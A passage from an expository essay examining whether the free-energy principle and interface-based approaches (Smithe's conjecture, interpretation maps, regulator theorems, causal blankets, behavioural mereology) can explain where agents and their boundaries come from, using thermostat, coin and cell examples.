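The steady state makes it even harder to describe an origin, because a steady-state density is the same at every time. One could try to include the origin with a density that covers both the times when a cell exists and the times when it doesn't. Take two places in a pond, one where the cell's interior will be and one just outside. When the cell is there, the inner place is rich in sugar with probability 0.9, and the outer place is poor in sugar with probability 0.9. Without a cell, both probabilities are 0.1. Suppose that in each situation the sugar levels in the two places are independent given the blanket.

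If the cell is there half the time and the blanket's state doesn't reveal whether it is, the combined density has no blanket. Finding sugar at the inner place is evidence that there is a cell, so it raises the probability that the outer place is poor in sugar from 0.5 to 0.82. If the blanket's state does reveal whether the cell is there, the blanket variables must have values even when there is no cell in the pond, which means the theorist has drawn the cell's boundary in open water before the cell exists.

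Friston answered in 2013 that real systems are only locally ergodic, meaning their averages settle down for a limited time, such as an organism's lifetime. This is reasonable, but it restricts the density to the period when the organism already exists. The path version avoids the steady state, but its equations fix which variables are internal from the first moment, so it doesn't cover the time before the organism exists either.

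### What the interface approach gives up

A critic could say that Smithe has kept the vocabulary of the free-energy principle but dropped what made it interesting, which was that the blanket derivation didn't require anyone to assume the beliefs. A theorist could start with air, glass and water and derive a belief about the air. Smithe specifies the generative model, the beliefs and the rule for revising them, so it is no surprise that the result is an agent. On this view, he has produced something like a notation, which is very useful for building agents but doesn't explain where they come from.

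The uses Smithe lists in the 2024 announcement support this reading, because they mostly address problems for someone who designs agents. He wants agents that can work with other software, and goals written as logical formulas whose truth can depend on what the agent is connected to. A manager could then pass a formal statement of a high-level goal down to the agents that carry it out.

The critic describes the change correctly but overstates the loss. In the blanket derivation, the theorist chooses which belief to assign to each internal state, so the beliefs don't come entirely from the physics. In the water tank, the assigned belief predicts the air temperature worse than a constant guess. The theorem also doesn't explain how boundaries form, so Smithe doesn't give up that explanation.

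### Was the principle ever a theory of origins?

Some philosophers and supporters of the principle would say that declaring the interface gives up no explanation, because the principle is a way of describing systems, not an empirical theory. The philosopher Mel Andrews makes the most detailed case for this view in *The math is not the territory* (2021). Andrews separates a model's structure, which is pure mathematics, from its construal, which is a scientist's interpretation of what that mathematics represents.

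The example is the Lotka–Volterra model. In 1910, Alfred Lotka proposed a pair of equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926, Vito Volterra used equations of the same form for fish in the Adriatic, where fishing had almost stopped during the First World War and predators had multiplied while their prey declined. One can test the equations only as a description of a particular reaction or a particular sea.

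Andrews argues that the free-energy principle is a structure of this kind, an "empty formalism", and does not count this as a fault. The name can suggest that the principle is about physical energy. In Richard Feynman's work on statistical mechanics, minimising free energy was indeed a way to approximate a physical energy. But when Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp adapted the method for neural networks in 1993, the quantity became purely statistical. Friston then interpreted it in terms of a system's motion. Minimising variational free energy therefore does not mean that a brain uses less physical energy. Andrews also agrees with another philosopher, Daniel Williams, that the principle "provides no information about how self-organization is causally generated", taking this as a description of what the term ought to mean.

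Many of Friston's collaborators now take a similar position. Ramstead says the principle is no more open to empirical refutation than calculus, although researchers can test specific models written with it, such as one for networks of neurons grown in a dish. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) use this position to answer the charge that they mistake a map for the territory. They say the principle describes things as if those things were making inferences, and that such a map presupposes a division into parts. This fits *On Bayesian Mechanics*, which covers only things that someone has already defined by a blanket. *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2024) likewise presents the principle as a way to model coupled objects.

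This is a coherent view of what the principle should be, but it doesn't fit everything its supporters have written. Ramstead and co-authors wrote in 2018 that the principle "explains, from first principles, the characteristics of biological systems" that resist decay. Andrews quotes this and objects that a formalism can't explain anything, but also accepts that Williams's verdict doesn't match how the literature has used the term. Friston's 2013 paper can be read either way. He calls life inevitable in the abstract, but in the conclusion he calls an organism's apparent self-regulation "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

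The comparison with calculus also protects the free-energy principle from less criticism than it seems to. Although experiments can't refute a theorem, a counterexample can refute a supposed one, and Biehl and colleagues refuted the free energy lemma this way. Whether a particular cell has a Markov blanket is an empirical question, as is whether a particular quantity changes smoothly enough for calculus to apply.

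Friston had argued that neural activity can be described exactly as inference at a suitable scale, as an astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere. Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, replies that such descriptions are exact only under idealised conditions, and that this doesn't discredit the free-energy principle. He prefers a comparison with Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped track will rise to its starting height on the other. Friction and air resistance stop any real ball from doing this, but the law is exact in an idealised model.

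Unlike the principle, however, Galileo's law lets anyone calculate the small effect of a small departure from ideal conditions. If friction takes 2 per cent of the energy that the ball gained on the way down, the ball rises to 98 per cent of its starting height. Sakthivadivel's work on weak blankets doesn't provide a similar estimate of how far a slightly leaky blanket would spoil the conclusion about inference. A reader who commented under Kirchhoff's reply also objected that Galileo took away a physical property, friction, whereas calling neural activity "inference" adds an interpretation.

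If the principle is a modelling tool, we can ask whether an interface serves the same purposes. Ramstead lists two uses for the principle. One is to simulate agents from a given generative model, which Smithe's construction also does. The other is to observe a thing's behaviour and identify the generative model that best explains it. A modeller who has declared an interface can still attempt this by declaring many models and comparing them, as with the thermostat circuit whose two states fitted one model of the room but not another. Having to supply the candidate models is a real limitation, but anyone who fits a generative model to data has to choose a family of models first.

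### What would an explanation have to include?

Other critics think a theory of life should explain where agents come from. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that anyone who claims that organisms create their own boundaries still needs a reason to prefer one partition of the world over the others.

Under Friston's principle, self-preservation is the single requirement that a living system keep showing the same most likely pattern of activity. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Nave argues that this account is inadequate for living things. Her reason, according to a summary by MIT Learn (2026), is that organisms are inherently unstable as well as complex.

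If a thermostat fails to keep a room warm, the room gets cold but the thermostat is still there, because its parts don't depend on the temperature it regulates. A cell that stops pumping ions across its membrane, however, may swell and burst. A description in terms of likely states treats both as systems with a set point, and leaves out that the cell's activity keeps the cell in existence.

Instead of free energy, Nave uses constraint closure, which she discusses in The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* A constraint, in this sense, is a structure that directs a process without being used up by it. A membrane is a constraint because it keeps enzymes close together. The enzymes are constraints too, because they direct the reactions that make the membrane's fats. A system has closure when each of its constraints depends on others in the system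 for its upkeep. A thermostat has constraints, such as its wiring, but no closure, because the current in the wires doesn't make new wire.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer also reject the emphasis on stability. They argue that an organism's history shapes what matters to it, and that this conflicts with the assumption of a steady state.

Some work on the free-energy principle already relies on biology to explain boundaries. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020) says that life has evolved mechanisms to generate, maintain and repair Markov blankets. If so, evolution and biochemistry explain the blanket, and the blanket then allows a description in terms of inference. *The Markov blankets of life* considers how things with blankets can assemble into a larger thing with its own blanket. This could help to explain how cells form an organism, but it assumes that the cells already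 exist.

Nave's critique convincingly identifies what the blanket derivation leaves out. Her alternative also has a gap, because closure describes how the parts of an organism sustain each other but not how such an arrangement first arose. Her critique applies to a declared interface too, because a Moore machine cannot destroy its own update map, and the modeller has to list even death in advance as a mode.

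### Two coupled coins

Composition builds a whole system from given parts. Explaining where agents come from would require the reverse, starting with a whole system and finding its parts. Smithe notes in his appendix that any two systems placed side by side form a system on their joint interface, but that not every system on a joint interface splits into two.

Two coins are enough to show this. Each shows heads or tails and receives no signals, and someone tosses both at every step. Now suppose someone fixes the coins to a strip of card so that both always land the same way up.

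| Result | Probability with separate coins | Probability with coupled coins |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| First heads, second tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| First tails, second heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each coin on its own shows heads half the time in both cases, so a complete description of each coin doesn't reveal whether they are coupled. No two separate coins can behave like the coupled pair, even if they are biased. If the first shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the result "first heads, second tails" has probability p(1 − q). This is zero only if p is 0, in which case the coins never both show heads, or q is 1, in which case they never both show tails. Giving the coins memory doesn't change this if they start out independent.

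Coupled pairs are also far more common than separate ones, in the sense that two separate coins have only two adjustable numbers, while a general distribution over their four joint results has three. The same is true of coins that turn over by a fixed rule, without chance. If a coin's next face depends only on its current one, it has four possible rules: stay, turn over, always show heads and always show tails. Two such coins therefore form 4 × 4 = 16 separate pairs. But there are 4^4 = 256 rules for the pair as a whole, since each of the four present results can lead to any of the four. If each coin's next face can also depend on the other's current face, each coin has 16 possible rules, and the 16 × 16 = 256 pairs cover every case. Whether a whole splits into parts therefore depends on which signals the modeller allows between them.

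The coupled random coins don't split even when each receives the other's present face as input, because their next faces depend on the same toss. A modeller can rebuild them only by adding something. A third machine could make the toss and send the result to both coins, or one coin, either the first or the second, could generate its next face a step ahead and send it to the other to copy. All of these produce the same record of heads and tails, so finding out which is right requires an intervention, such as cutting a wire.

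Even a system that does split may split in more than one way. Suppose the two coins are separate and fair, and consider whether they match. The probability of a match is 1/2 whatever the first coin shows, so "first coin" and "match" are independent. Together, they also determine what the second coin shows. We therefore can't tell from the probabilities whether the system consists of two coins or of one coin and a match. People would choose the coins because they can pick each one up, but that fact about the objects isn't in the distribution.

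The blanket derivation avoids this problem only because the theorist divides the states into η, s, a and μ beforehand, and Smithe's construction avoids it because the modeller supplies the parts. To find an agent in a system that nobody has divided, either programme would need an additional rule for choosing among possible divisions.

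## Can an account that starts from an interface still find agents in physics?

An account that starts from an interface can find beliefs in a physical system, but only after someone has specified the system's boundary. Several methods take a system with specified inputs and test whether its states can stand for beliefs. They usually find many sets of beliefs that fit. Two other methods look for the boundary, but neither picks out one part of the world as the agent.

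### Smithe's conjecture

Smithe's doctrines are functors (maps between categories that preserve how arrows combine) that turn statistical models into dynamical systems. Each model comes with a way to approximate its posteriors and a score such as free energy. Smithe calls this package a statistical game, which the resulting system plays. He would also like a functor in the other direction, from any random dynamical system to the inference problem it can best be seen as solving. In *Polynomial Life* he expected this functor to be a "left adjoint" to some doctrine. *Compositional Active Inference II* leaves the question to future work.

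Rounding up is a simple example of a left adjoint. If a school trip would fill 2.3 coaches, the school has to book 3. For any load x and any whole number n,

⌈x⌉ ≤ n exactly when x ≤ n

where ⌈x⌉ is x rounded up. Anyone who wants to know which fleets are large enough therefore needs only the rounded number. In Smithe's conjecture, games replace whole numbers, dynamical systems replace real numbers, and "has a map to" replaces "is at most". Let D be the doctrine, θ a system and L(θ) its best game. Then, for every game g,

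maps from L(θ) to g correspond to maps from θ to D(g)

Any translation of θ into a system that plays g would have to pass through L(θ).

A proof would show that the best game is unique, apart from relabelling, once the modeller has fixed the doctrine and the permitted maps. That would improve on the blanket derivation, in which the theorist chooses a belief for each internal state. Smithe thinks it would be an important step towards showing that the free-energy principle is universal, or towards finding the conditions that any replacement must satisfy.

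But it wouldn't show that the system performs inference. A system could have a best game that it doesn't play, because θ and D(L(θ)) might be different systems, just as rounding up takes both 2.1 and 2.9 to 3, though neither is 3. The best game might also depend on the doctrine. Smithe has described several doctrines, including the Laplace doctrine, a version that also learns the model's parameters, and one for whole trajectories. He doesn't say which should have the adjoint.

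The interface remains a premise. Smithe defines a separate category of games and a separate category of systems for each interface, and the adjoint would relate the two categories for the same interface. Someone has to list the signals between a thermostat and its room before asking for the thermostat's best game. An isolated house, taken as a whole, has the trivial interface, so there is nothing for it to infer.

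Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. A refutation for a particular doctrine could be short, because any functor with a left adjoint preserves limits, such as products. The nearest proved result concerns exact inference and depends on a definition of when a machine's states count as beliefs.

### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, supply that definition. They begin with a machine that has internal states μ, inputs s, and a probability for each next state given the present state and input. An observer then proposes two things:

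- a model, κ(η′, s | η), which gives the probability that a hidden state η changes to η′ and produces the input s
- an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state μ a belief q_μ(η) about the hidden state

Together these give a forecast. Let q_μ(η′, s) be the probability, starting from the belief q_μ, that the next hidden state is η′ and the next input is s. Let q_μ(s) be the total over all η′. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine can go from μ to μ′ on receiving s,

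q_μ(η′, s) = q_μ(s) q_μ′(η′)

This is Bayes' rule, with the posterior stored in the machine's next state.

The two-state thermostat circuit, which stores only its last reading, passes this test for the model it matched earlier, in which the room becomes cold or warm at random before each reading. For a cold room and a low reading, the equation becomes 0.4 = 0.5 × 0.8. Other models fit the same circuit equally well:

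| Model | Belief that the room is cold, after "low" | Belief that the room is cold, after "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Room changes at random, thermometer right 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Room changes at random, thermometer right 20 per cent of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Room changes at random, thermometer right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Room never changes, thermometer always right | 1 | 0 |

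In the second row, the circuit "believes" that a low reading means a warm room. Under the model in the last row, a reading can never change, but readings do change, and when they do, the belief jumps from one certainty to the other. The equation permits this because such a reading has probability zero under the model, so both sides are zero whatever the new belief is. Virgo and his co-authors call these inputs "subjectively impossible" and suggest several ways to tighten the definition.

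A machine can have useful beliefs without storing probabilities. Suppose it stores only a number k, which starts at zero, goes up by one after each low reading and goes down by one after each high one. If the room never changes, the thermometer is right 75 per cent of the time and the odds are even at the start, then the correct probability that the room is cold is 3^k / (1 + 3^k). This is 0.75 when k is 1 and 0.9 when k is 2.

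### How this differs from the free-energy argument

The blanket derivation takes its model from the steady-state density of the whole system, agent and world together. An interpretation map requires no steady state, because the observer proposes the model and the test involves only the machine. A consistent set of beliefs can therefore be wrong about the real room. This seems right for a theory of belief, since moving a thermostat to a greenhouse doesn't change how it works inside. Consistency must also hold at every step of every run, whereas the theorem of Da Costa and colleagues concerns the expected internal state.

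In an appendix, Virgo and colleagues look for an interpretation map and a consistency equation in Friston's work. The belief built from the synchronisation map has the right form to be an interpretation map, but they don't know whether it obeys any consistency equation. If it does, the equation would have to describe approximate inference in continuous time. Their own definition covers only perception, though Biehl and Virgo have since extended it to agents that act on their beliefs.

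Trivial interpretations are a more serious problem. Every machine has one, because the observer can always choose a model with a single hidden state, and some machines have only trivial ones. If a finite machine can go from any state to any state on any input, however rarely, the consistency equation forces every state to carry the same belief. If the thermostat circuit stored the wrong reading once in a million times, it would still control the room almost perfectly, but all its exact interpretations would be trivial.

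The derivation from physics begins with noise of this kind. In the water tank, random disturbances act on the water itself, so it can go from any temperature to any other. If the result for finite machines carries over to continuous ones, the water has only trivial exact interpretations. One can avoid this by describing a system at a scale where noise rarely changes its state and ignoring the errors that remain, as engineers do with digital circuits. An equation for approximate inference might also tolerate small errors, but Virgo and colleagues leave that to later work.

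### A proved adjunction

Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, proves a theorem of the same form as Smithe's conjecture. Virgo considers two kinds of machine with the same inputs and outputs. The first is a random process with a hidden state. The second, a unifilar machine, observes such a process. Its current state gives the probability of each output, and that state, together with the input and output it sees, determines its next state.

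Every hidden process has an ideal observer, whose states are probability distributions over the hidden states, updated by Bayes' rule. Virgo proves that the functor from hidden processes to ideal observers has a left adjoint. A map from any other observer into the ideal one is then an interpretation of that observer. His main practical example is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. It stores the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, and the interpretation map turns them into a distribution over positions.

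If the ideal-observer functor is the doctrine, the left adjoint gives each observer its best hidden process, which is the observer itself. For the two-state circuit, with both readings equally likely, the best "world" has two states, L and H. It produces a reading at random and moves to the matching state. When the circuit is in state L, the interpretation assigns probability 1 to the world being in state L.

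The first three interpretations in the table follow from this one by relabelling. In the first, for example, L becomes "cold" with probability 0.8 and "warm" with probability 0.2. So the adjunction exists and the best description is unique, but it describes a copy of the circuit's own memory and leaves out the room. Smithe's version might be more informative, because it uses approximate inference and different maps. Virgo leaves the exact relation between his machines and Smithe's lenses to future work, and notes that unifilar machines in general don't seem to compose the way lenses do.

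*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead ignores internal states and interprets only a system's externally visible behaviour. One system can still have many interpretations.

### Regulators and their models

A goal narrows the choice of interpretation. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system, but their theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a version that covers every regulator, using a weaker definition of a model.

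They take an agent and an environment that already share an interface, and an observer chooses a "good set" of joint states. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R, which is a non-empty collection of good joint states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The belief assigned to an internal state is then a list of possibilities without probabilities:

B(μ) = all η such that (μ, η) is in R

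Suppose a room's temperature rises by one degree at each step with the heater on and falls by one degree with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 22 degrees or above, switches it on at 20 or below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The goal is to keep the temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. Starting from 20 degrees with the heater on, the system cycles through four joint states, which form a regulating set, though there are also larger ones.

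| Regulating set | Belief with the heater on | Belief with the heater off |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle of four states | 20 or 21 degrees | 21 or 22 degrees |
| The largest possible set | 19 to 24 degrees | 20 to 25 degrees |

In the first row, someone who knows that the heater is on can infer that the room is at 20 or 21, so it will be at 21 or 22 after the next step. If the thermostat then switches off, the room must be at 22, which is on the list for "off". Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way update consistently exactly when the system can't leave R. Their definition lets a belief lose information. For example, even when the room must be at 21 with the heater on, the belief goes back to "20 or 21".

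The theorem is general because it requires little of a system. Virgo and colleagues describe the beliefs as the regulating set in another form. Their example of a trivial model is a doorstop, which counts as a good regulator even though it has only one state and its belief about the door never changes. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't yet have a measure of where a system lies between the two.

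Virgo and colleagues began this work partly to understand Friston's 2019 monograph without some of its approximations and technical assumptions. Beliefs come from a set that the system can't leave, much as the synchronisation map comes from a steady state, but they don't know whether the two are precisely connected. Noise is again an obstacle, because the theorem covers deterministic systems. With noise in the water tank, no bounded set of temperatures could be a regulating set, because a large enough disturbance can always carry the system out of it.

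### The internal model principle

Control engineers have had a related result since the 1970s. According to the internal model principle, a controller that fully cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what a well-known version of it assumes:

1. The system divides into an environment, a controller, and a plant (the thing under control), and nothing affects the environment.
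2. From any starting point, the system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once on target, the controller runs by itself, and its next state no longer depends on the plant.
4. On target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

A model here is a map from one system's states onto another's that gives the same result whether applied before or after a time step. The first three assumptions are enough to make the controller a model of the whole system, itself included. The fourth makes it a model of the environment alone, but Baltieri and colleagues find that assumption hard to motivate.

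They then prove that every such model gives an interpretation map. Suppose a heating controller has to compensate for the outdoor temperature, which depends only on whether it is morning, afternoon, evening or night. Once the temperature is on target, the controller steps through four settings like a timer. A week has 28 such periods, so each setting corresponds to seven of them. The map interprets the "night" setting as the belief that it is night on one of the seven days.

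This kind of inference is limited, because the controller's beliefs never overlap (each period belongs to one setting) and it ignores its observations when on target. The thermostat in the last example falls outside the theorem because it keeps responding to the temperature. Baltieri and colleagues also note that noise can make the third assumption fail, since a controller may have to keep correcting for noise to stay within a margin of error. The regulator theorem is stronger in this respect, as it requires neither the third assumption nor a controller that can observe the whole plant.

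### Finding the signals

All of these methods begin after someone has separated the machine from its surroundings. Causal blankets begin slightly earlier. *Causal Blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) introduced them as a way to find sensory and active variables in data. The method takes a process that someone has divided into two parts and groups the possible histories of each part by their effect on the other. Two histories of the room belong together if, whatever the circuit has done so far, they give the same probabilities for the circuit's next state. The sensory variable is the group that the room's history falls into. Grouping the circuit's histories by their effect on the room gives the active variable in the same way.

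Suppose we record the air temperature to a tenth of a degree, but the circuit responds only to whether it is below 20 degrees. Every history that ends below 20 then has the same effect, so the sensory variable has two values. If the room responds only to whether the heater is on, the active variable also has two values. The method finds this interface from the statistics, so nobody has to declare it. It doesn't require a steady state or a process whose future depends only on its present. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor suggest that a continuous-time version could help compare their machines with versions of the blanket derivation that let internal and external states influence each other directly.

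However, every two-part process has a causal blanket, so having one doesn't distinguish agents from other things. The loop of air, thermometer, circuit and switch can be divided in two in seven ways, and all seven have causal blankets. The method also detects only signals that make a difference in the data. If the room never gets cold, the method can't reveal that the circuit would respond to a low reading.

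The coupled coins from the last section show another limit. Each toss is independent of all earlier ones, so neither coin's past affects the other, and both variables have a single value. Yet the coins always land the same way up. Rosas and colleagues recognise that a causal blanket doesn't always describe a system well as two interacting parts, and they relate how well it works to integrated information, a measure of how far a whole goes beyond its parts.

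### Finding the parts

Brendan Fong, David Jaz Myers and David Spivak start with an undivided whole in *Behavioral Mereology* (2018). Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. They describe a system by the set of all its possible behaviours, and define a part as a map from that set onto a set of behaviours for the part, so each behaviour of the whole determines what the part does. A part is then a way to group the behaviours of the whole, where two behaviours belong together if the part does the same thing in both.

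One toss of two separate coins has four possible results, which we can group in 15 ways. The coarsest grouping puts all four results together, and the finest, which keeps them all separate, is the whole system. Three of the others divide the results into two pairs, according to the first coin, the second coin, or whether the coins match. Any two of these three split the system as well as any other two, as "first coin" and "match" did in the last section. In the theory, "match" is as much a part of the system as either coin.

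Fong, Myers and Spivak then study how a constraint on one part limits another. One part's behaviour ensures a property of another part if that property holds in every compatible behaviour of the whole, and allows the property if it holds in at least one. Heads on the first coin ensures heads on the second when the coins are coupled, but only allows it when they are separate. The theory has no probabilities, so it treats coins that match 99 per cent of the time the same as separate ones, since all four results are still possible.

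### Which gap does each programme fill?

The interface approach leaves open where the agent's boundary lies and which beliefs its states carry. The blanket derivation was supposed to answer both questions.

| Programme | What someone has to supply | What it finds | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithe's conjecture | An interface, a system on it and a doctrine | The best inference problem, if the adjoint exists | Interpretation |
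| Interpretation maps | A machine with inputs, and a candidate model | Whether a set of beliefs is consistent | Interpretation |
| Regulator theorem | An agent, an environment, a goal and a regulating set | A list of possibilities for each internal state | Interpretation |
| Internal model principle | An environment, a plant, a controller and target states | A model in the controller | Interpretation |
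| Causal blankets | A division into two parts, and their joint statistics | The signals that pass between them | Boundary, but only the signals |
| Behavioural mereology | All possible behaviours of the whole | Every possible part, and the constraints between parts | Boundary, but only the options |

One could use these methods in sequence. Mereology would list the ways to divide a system, causal blankets would find the signals for each division, and interpretation maps would test for beliefs. This would produce a long, unranked list of possible agents. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm for moving blankets does rank divisions by how simply they describe the data, and Virgo and colleagues likewise suggest scoring each choice.

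They also suggest a biological rule, under which the good set would contain all the states in which the system still exists. This would make survival the goal, as critics of the free-energy principle such as Nave would want, but it wouldn't find a cell's boundary. If a cell in a pond stays within a regulating set, its left half does too, with the right half counted as part of the environment, because the left half exists for as long as the whole cell does. By this rule, the left half is therefore an equally good regulator of itself.
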